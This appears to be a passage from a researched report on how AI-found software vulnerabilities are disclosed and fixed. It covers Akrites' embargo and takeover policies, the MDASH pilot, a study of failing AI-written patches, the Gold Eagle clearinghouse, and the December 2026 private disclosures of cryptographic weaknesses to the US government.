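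Jonathan Corbet, who edits the Linux news site LWN, raised a different objection on social media. He argued that flaws AI models can find are not secret, so treating them as secret may only delay the fixes. Akrites' own estimate of 30 per cent duplicates gives his argument some support. One reply was that once the easy flaws are gone, finding a real one will take someone who knows the project and can guide the model carefully. Another was that a short period of secrecy gives maintainers time to look for similar mistakes.

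Akrites has partly avoided this argument by letting each project set its own embargo. That would usually mean no embargo for the Linux kernel, whose rules treat bugs found with AI as public, and a public issue for a minor flaw in curl. Akrites can't both honour those policies and treat confidentiality as non-negotiable, and Perron's promise to use larger projects' existing procedures suggests that it will honour the policies. For small projects with no written policy, which are most likely to need Akrites, the response team will probably follow its own preference for secrecy.

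### Fixes over a maintainer's head

Gentoo developer Eli Schwartz had heard that Akrites would declare itself "maintainer of last resort" of any project that didn't fix its flaws fast enough. He thought companies that had failed to support volunteers were now offering to replace them. David Wheeler pointed out that Akrites says it will step in only where a critical package has no active maintainer.

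Sebastian Pipping then asked for an official definition of "active", since a maintainer might count as inactive after some number of weeks without a fix, or only after a long period without any change to the code. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who does not speak for Akrites, pointed to an article by Alpha-Omega as the likely method. The definition could affect many projects, as Robinson estimates that between 16 and 40 per cent of open-source projects are abandoned or retired but still in use.

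Schwartz also quoted a new policy from pkgconf, a tool that finds the libraries a program needs when developers build it. Its maintainers refuse any deadline or embargo they have not agreed to, and won't accept secrecy as a condition of receiving a report. They also object to anyone else describing pkgconf as unmaintained. An organisation that breaks these rules risks having everyone who acts for it banned. If the offender works for a consortium's programme, the ban covers the whole programme, so one engineer's breach could exclude all of Akrites.

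pkgconf's licence does allow anyone to publish a modified copy under a different name. Emily Shepherd made the same distinction, arguing that a licence to change the code may give nobody the right to use the project's name. Aaron Rainbolt thought this was splitting hairs. He cited cJSON, an unmaintained library in which AI had found many flaws, and said that Akrites could rename its copy if it had to. The Linux Foundation had already backed a renamed copy of the database Redis, called Valkey, after Redis changed its licence.

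Renaming settles the legal question but makes the fix less useful. The phone maker that builds the thumbnail library into its app follows releases under the old name. If Akrites publishes a repaired copy under a new name, the phone maker has to notice it, trust it and switch. If Akrites took over the original name, the fix would reach everyone at once, but this is how the attacker "Jia Tan" got into xz. Bachmeyer called Akrites' approach "incredibly hostile" partly for that reason.

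Two cases from 2025 show when a last resort would help and when it might not. libxslt had patches from Apple and Google engineers but no maintainer to accept them, so Akrites could have released the fixes. libxml2 carried a notice that it was unmaintained, yet new volunteers took it over within about three months of the old maintainer's announcement. If Akrites had stepped in during the first week, those volunteers might have found the role already filled, or users might have had to choose between two versions. Robinson prefers to find new people to maintain abandoned projects. In TFiR's *AI Finds Open Source Vulnerabilities in Hours*, he said that this is part of the response team's job and that he is encouraging member companies to take on some of these projects.

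### The GitHub and Microsoft pilot

On 17 November 2026, GitHub and its owner Microsoft reported on a pilot codenamed MDASH, in which they reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports and sent these privately to six open-source projects (Wolf and Cochran, 2026, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*). "Thousands" means at least 2,000, so the companies held back at least 95 per cent of the AI's findings.

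By contrast, Anthropic's OSS Scanner emails its results, without a human check, to maintainers who ask for them. If a maintainer needed 30 minutes to check each raw finding, 2,000 findings would take the six projects 1,000 hours in total. In the pilot, GitHub and Microsoft did this checking. They have staff to assign to it, unlike the two volunteers who maintain the thumbnail library.

The 99 reports still left each project with 16 or 17 to handle on average. At curl, a report takes the security team between 1.5 and 12 hours in total, so 16 reports would take between 24 and 192 hours. A volunteer with ten hours a month would need more than two months even in the best case. Sending all the reports at once would overwhelm a small project almost as surely as a flood of bad reports, though the maintainers' time would be better spent.

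How much the filtering helped depends on how many of the 99 the maintainers accepted and how many came with a working fix. Checking reports before sending them does not guarantee acceptance. Anthropic's other AI agents checked the 45 reports that curl received in November, and curl accepted five as vulnerabilities. The pilot's filter was much stricter than the one used for curl, at least by volume, but a strict filter can discard real flaws. If even 2 per cent of 1,900 discarded findings were real, 38 flaws would remain in the code, unreported to the maintainers.

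### Do AI-written patches work?

Akrites requires a patch with every report, FFmpeg's volunteers wanted one from Google, and libxml2's new maintainers ask for one from anyone worried about a flaw. Finders can now supply patches with little effort, because a model that finds a flaw can also propose a repair. Researchers at the password-manager company 1Password tested such repairs. Half of them didn't work, according to the title of a podcast interview with one of the researchers, *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet* (Bressers, 2026).

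The team began on 20 May 2026 and asked language models to repair six real vulnerabilities. It chose severe ones, with an average CVSS score of about 9, because defenders in a hurry are most likely to turn to a model for those. The vulnerabilities were also no more than about two months old, because models learn from public code and may recall the published fix for an older flaw. Bressers had once shown a model an entry from a contest for deliberately confusing programs, and the model identified the year of the contest. Many earlier studies used flaws that were six to 18 months old, which probably made the models look better than they were. The team's last criterion was whether a patch touched more than one code file, which Hoodlet called surprisingly important.

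Six flaws is a small sample, even with multiple patches for each. If all the patches for one flaw tend to succeed or fail together, the study amounts to six trials, and three failures are compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about 12 to 88 per cent. The flaws were also much more serious than most of what curl receives, and newer models may do better. The study is good evidence that AI patches for severe new flaws often fail, but only weak evidence that they fail exactly half the time.

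The kind of failure is more worrying than the number of failures. The researchers called their paper FLAWED, for "fix-like artifacts with embedded defects", because the bad patches looked like fixes. A patch that doesn't compile takes a maintainer a minute to reject. One that looks right may get through review, and the project will then announce a fix for a hole that is still open. Attackers can learn from the announcement where to look, while users who have installed the update think they are safe. An incomplete fix for SharePoint had similar consequences in 2025, though there is no sign that AI wrote it.

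### What a patch saves

A supplied patch helps a maintainer only if it saves more time than it takes to check. Suppose a fix takes *w* hours to write, a supplied patch takes *r* hours to check, and the patch works with probability *p*. If the maintainer spots every bad patch and writes those fixes from scratch, each patch saves *pw* − *r* hours on average. When half of patches fail, they save time on average only if writing a fix takes more than twice as long as checking a patch. If a fix takes ten hours to write and a patch takes two to check, the average saving is three hours when half of patches work and seven when nine in ten do.

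At curl, *w* is often small because most of the work is judging the report, and a patch does little to help with that. A patch helps more when a flaw is clearly real and hard to fix, or at a project like libxslt, where nobody was available to write one.

Maintainers won't spot every bad patch, so it matters who checks patches before them. If half of 100 patches are bad, and a test rejects 80 per cent of the bad ones and accepts all the good ones, 60 patches pass and ten of those are bad. A second test of the same quality would leave two bad patches among 52, but only if it catches different mistakes. Rerunning the same crash-triggering file would not help, because a patch can stop that crash without fixing the underlying error.

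Maintainers who ask for patches therefore need to ask for tested ones. The kernel's May 2026 guidance comes close to this. Akrites tests the patches that reporters send before passing them on, and Google has an engineer review CodeMender's patches during its trial. Both practices leave some of the work with the organisations that produce the findings, as FFmpeg's volunteers had asked. An untested patch from a stranger shifts that work back to the maintainer. It also no longer shows that the sender understood the problem, since a model can write the patch as easily as the report.

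Projects that refuse AI-written code benefit less from shared response teams and ready-made fixes. Google sends them no patches, and GNOME's tracker no longer forwards them security reports. Robinson told TFiR that the worst outcome would be thousands of reports sent to projects without help acting on them. For projects that refuse AI-written code, someone at Akrites or elsewhere would have to write the fixes by hand.

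## Gold Eagle and the cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

Companies and foundations run Akrites and its rivals. In July 2026 the US government opened its own clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, to collect the vulnerabilities that AI systems find and organise their repair. In December it emerged that two AI companies had told the government about weaknesses that no clearinghouse could patch, because they were in the mathematics of the cryptography that protects the internet.

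### How Gold Eagle works

Gold Eagle grew out of Executive Order 14409, which the White House published in June. According to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*, the Treasury Department houses it, and the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and CISA support it. Companies, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies can take part. Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, the home of CERT/CC, helped build the platform that receives reports.

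Staff check that a reported flaw is real and compare it with other reports so that two teams don't work on the same flaw. A team of government and industry engineers then decides what to fix first and works on the fixes. The parties share reports through a separate system called the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment, which is also the name of the system CERT/CC released in 2020. Akrites is building on the same system, which should at least make it easier for Gold Eagle and Akrites to exchange reports.

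When it launched, Gold Eagle was already accepting and checking reports, but its administrators were still working out how to pass them on without leaks. A clearinghouse in that state is a store of unrepaired flaws, which Moussouris had warned against in 2021. The Record's account of the launch includes no figures for flaws received or repaired.

Open-source software providers are taking part, though "provider" could mean Red Hat or the two volunteers who maintain the thumbnail library. If a power company reports a flaw in that library, somebody must still ask the volunteers to accept a fix. If the engineers wrote the fix before contacting them, the volunteers would face the same difficulty as with Akrites. A project such as pkgconf, which refuses embargoes it has not agreed to, might not cooperate at all.

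### Sharing flaws with a government

Gold Eagle depends on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which shields companies from lawsuits over the threat information they share with the government and one another. Congress had to renew the law by September 2026, and an official told reporters that without renewal the effort would be "fundamentally challenged". A company may break a confidentiality agreement by reporting a flaw in a supplier's product, or create evidence against itself by reporting a flaw in its own. The law protects sharing, but it is less clear who would be liable if a patch written by a mixed team of officials and company engineers disabled a hospital's systems.

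The government wants Gold Eagle to reduce duplicated work, but Gold Eagle is one more hub alongside Akrites, Athena, Lightwell and OSERA. If three hubs each heard of a random half of 100 flaws and removed all their own repeats, they would still send maintainers 150 reports, covering on average 87 or 88 different flaws. More than 40 per cent of the reports would be repeats, and no hub could tell which ones. Gold Eagle would help only if the other hubs checked their reports against its records.

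The Pentagon's support for Gold Eagle raises a harder problem, because the Pentagon includes the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks into foreign systems as well as protecting American ones. Gold Eagle is therefore close to the American version of China's system that Cary imagined in 2024. However, it relies on voluntary sharing, and The Record does not report that the NSA can read the flaws it receives.

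The government already has a procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, for deciding whether to disclose flaws that its agencies find. Christopher Soghoian, a privacy and security specialist, considers it tilted toward secrecy (Soghoian 2026, in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*). A finder outside the government can guard against secrecy more simply, by also telling the maintainers and setting a deadline. Under Anthropic's 2027 rules, an agency that learned of a flaw from the company could usually exploit it in secret for little more than a month. That limit would disappear if the clearinghouse controlled the publication date.

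Officials presented Gold Eagle as a service for American industry and infrastructure, and did not state a role for foreign vendors. A German maker of factory controls would have to hear about a flaw in its own product, because only it could write the fix. It is less clear whether the company would hear about a flaw in a component it uses, or would want to send its own unrepaired flaws to a body that the Pentagon supports. Vendors that sell the affected product in China would also have to follow that country's two-day reporting rule.

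### A week of warnings

Cryptography lets a browser hide a password from eavesdroppers and check that a website or software update is genuine. Much of the cryptography in use today would fail against a sufficiently powerful quantum computer, which could solve certain mathematical problems far faster than an ordinary computer. Nobody has built one that powerful, but the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets American civilian cryptographic standards, has approved "post-quantum" replacements in preparation. Organisations had expected to spend years adopting them.

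On Monday 30 November 2026 Anthropic published research on the mathematics behind those replacements, describing a theoretical attack that independent cryptographers judged impractical. Two days later the NSA told the operators of America's classified and military networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, citing AI companies' private disclosures of discoveries affecting cryptography in current use. Readers could easily assume that both announcements concerned the same research. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, called the disclosure process "messy and confusing".

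On the day the NSA issued its urgent advice, it also joined CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director in stating that the advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The two messages are compatible, because an organisation that needs years to replace its cryptography should start long before an attack is practical. But they seemed to conflict, and the public had no details that would help reconcile them. Bitcoin plunged and the shares of security companies soared, according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), which takes its title from an American official's attempt to calm people.

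In a joint statement on Saturday 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI wrote that their researchers had separately found weaknesses "in recent months" while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). They said they had promptly told the US government and consulted it on "what to disclose and when". According to the statement, the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics, did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, and were unrelated to the research of 30 November. The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods and the dates of discovery.

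They also restricted access to the findings and said they were strengthening the safeguards that stop their models from helping to develop such attacks. Both had planned to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography over several years, but they now intend to finish in the first half of 2027 and to move critical systems earlier.

### Who else was told

The companies name no recipient except the US government. On 3 December, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told journalists that the agency had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) quotes him as saying that the discovery was new and valid. He referred questions to the NSA about who had made it and why the details were secret.

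Cloudflare also knew something. Its chief executive, Matthew Prince, wrote "Yes, we were briefed on something" in a post that Tsai (2026) reproduces in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, but he did not say who had briefed the company. Paoletto, in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, reports that eight companies publicly supported the government's advice on 2 December: Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle. Their support doesn't show that the other five had been told about the weaknesses, because a company could endorse faster adoption of post-quantum standards without knowing about them.

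NIST ought to have been among the first to know, since it would have to withdraw or revise any affected standard. Late on 3 December it published a short statement expressing confidence in its post-quantum standards and promising an earlier date for retiring the old ones. But Soghoian points out that the expression of confidence appears to concern Anthropic's published research. NIST may not have known about the private findings, or may have known and been unable to discuss them.

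The same uncertainty applies to the people who maintain cryptographic libraries, the shared code that most programs use for encryption. Valsorda, who maintains the Go language's library, published an analysis that tried to infer the problem from the wording of the NSA's guidance. This suggests that nobody had briefed him, since Soghoian understands that those who know are sworn to secrecy. Little can be inferred from this about the maintainers of other libraries, who might be silent because they are sworn to secrecy or because they haven't been briefed.

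| Who | What the public record shows | Knew by | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA, CISA and the national cyber director's office | AI companies disclosed the findings to the government | 2 December | NSA |
| Cloudflare | Its chief executive confirmed a briefing | 3 December | Tsai |
| Britain's NCSC | The US told it through classified channels | 3 December | Martin |
| NIST | It commented on Anthropic's published research | unknown | Soghoian |
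| Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and Oracle | They endorsed the American advice | unknown | Paoletto |
| Other allies and library maintainers | The companies' statement does not mention them | unknown | Anthropic |

American agencies learned of Meltdown and Spectre at the same time as the public, but in 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government first. The NSA had a say in what everyone else would learn, and at least one ally depended on Washington to pass the news on.

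This gives the NSA a possible conflict of interest, because the weakness that endangers American systems might also help it read foreign messages. Soghoian asks whether the agency already knew and had kept quiet, which would have deprived everyone else of years of preparation. He offers no evidence that it did, and only people with access to classified information could say. Whitehouse's remark that the discovery was new counts slightly against this, though the NSA may not have told Britain everything.

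### HAWK, and what Anthropic did publish

Anthropic had handled an earlier cryptographic finding differently. HAWK was a digital signature scheme, a way to prove that a message or program comes from its stated author. Its designers had entered it in NIST's process for choosing post-quantum standards, where it had survived two years of expert review. On 28 July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described how Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had taken about 60 hours to find an attack that effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day, according to a September account on PostQuantum.com.

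Cryptographers measure strength in bits, and a scheme with *k* bits of strength takes about 2ᵏ steps to break. Halving the strength from 128 bits to 64 therefore cuts the work from 2¹²⁸ steps to 2⁶⁴, a factor of about 18 billion billion.

Nobody's messages depended on HAWK, so an embargo would have protected no one. The only repair needed was to withdraw the proposal, and publishing the attack helped other designers avoid the same mistake. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who thought there could be no better time for AI to become good at testing cryptography than while the world was still choosing replacements.

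Outsiders could also check the HAWK result. Green (2026) explains in *some notes about anthropics new results* that an attack like this one runs in a few hours against a weakened version of the scheme, so anyone given the code can see whether it recovers the keys. The public has to take the December findings on the word of the two companies and the agencies that know about them. The joint statement does not include a hash like those in Anthropic's ledger, which would have let outsiders check the claim once the findings are published, without revealing anything now.

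But HAWK being unused does not fully explain the difference, because Anthropic has also published research on cryptography that people use. The July announcement included a faster attack on AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data. The attack worked on a version with seven rounds of scrambling, while the standard 128-bit version has ten. The research of 30 November concerned standards that organisations were already adopting.

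| Finding | Is the cryptography in use? | Practical effect on it | Published? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK | No | Designers withdrew it | 28 July |
| Seven-round AES | Only the full ten-round version | None | 28 July |
| Post-quantum standards | Yes, increasingly | Theoretical attack, judged impractical | 30 November |
| Private findings of Anthropic and OpenAI | Yes | Real, but no immediate threat | No |

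Anthropic seems to have published when the attack could not harm anyone soon, whether or not the cryptography was in use. This rule is sensible, but it relies on the finder's judgement of how quickly someone else could improve the attack.

### Why replacing cryptography takes so long

The thumbnail library's volunteers can fix a flaw by releasing corrected code, but fixing a weakness in an algorithm's mathematics means replacing the algorithm. Both ends of every connection need the new one, so browsers, servers, payment terminals and medical devices must all change, and nobody has updated some of them in years. The NCSC's timetable gives even the highest-priority systems until the end of 2030, and Whitehouse did not shorten it in December. That is just over four years, about 16 times the 90 days that finders used to give vendors.

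Few secrets would last until the end of 2030 if AI models can find them. If someone else has a 10 per cent chance of finding a weakness each year, the chance of rediscovery by then is 35 per cent. If the chance is 50 per cent every 90 days, rediscovery is 80 per cent likely by the middle of 2027, when Anthropic and OpenAI expect to have finished moving their own systems, and almost certain by the end of 2030. Both rates are assumptions, and outsiders cannot choose between them because the companies have not disclosed when each made its discovery or whether they found the same weakness.

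Secrecy can therefore only give defenders more time, but that time is unusually valuable. The NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later, and a new algorithm protects only messages sent after it is installed. Under a planning rule associated with the mathematician Michele Mosca, if data must stay secret for *x* years, replacing the cryptography takes *y* years, and attackers will be able to break it in *z* years, some of the data is exposed whenever *x* + *y* > *z*. A hospital that needs four years to change its systems and must protect records for 20 years is safe only if nobody can break the old cryptography for 24 years. Publishing an attack method would shorten *z* for every attacker at once, and no patch could lengthen it again.

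Withholding the algorithms' names is harder to defend than withholding the methods. A hospital with a small technical staff has to decide which of its older systems to replace first, and the names would help it choose. Anthropic and OpenAI can make that decision for their own systems with full knowledge, which presumably helps them finish sooner. Defenders can still begin without the names, because the main advice, to move to the post-quantum standards, is the same whichever algorithm is weak. Large services will also do much of the work for the public. Whitehouse said that post-quantum encryption already protected about 70 per cent of British internet traffic, and that ordinary users would receive the rest through automatic updates.

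On the other hand, a name would show attackers where to look, much as the Berlin contest pointed them to SharePoint. Attackers already know from the warnings that there is something to find, and several well-known specialists have published guesses about what it is. Those guesses may mislead defenders more than attackers, who can test them. Soghoian also fears that frightened organisations will rush the change and break important systems, which is plausible given the buggy patches for Meltdown and Spectre. Unlike Project Zero's early announcements, the December notices gave neither a product nor a date for publishing the details.

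### A first look for the NSA

The government may want to make this arrangement permanent. Reuters reported on 6 December that the NSA was considering security clearances for sensitive cryptographic work with AI and limits on commercial users' ability to find weaknesses (published in The Jerusalem Post as *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*). *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the agency might also require a first look at findings, and that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused such work.

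Two days later, the NSA denied that it was slowing AI, in response to reports that it had asked the companies to pause (Barrett 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). The companies could have paused without being asked, so the denial doesn't settle whether the work has stopped or what rules will follow.

Anthropic and OpenAI had already argued against restrictions in their joint statement, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who had written that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. This argument is convincing for research in general, since anyone with a good enough model can work on the mathematics, but less convincing for a short delay before publication, which the companies had accepted for their own findings.

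A compulsory first look would go further than the European reporting duty. Like the Chinese rules, it would tell the state about a weakness before most of the people it endangers, and the agency told would be the NSA, which breaks codes. Requiring clearances would also exclude most foreign researchers, who do much of the public testing of cryptography. If the rule also covered unused schemes, the NSA would have learned of HAWK's weakness before HAWK's designers, even though HAWK had no users to protect.
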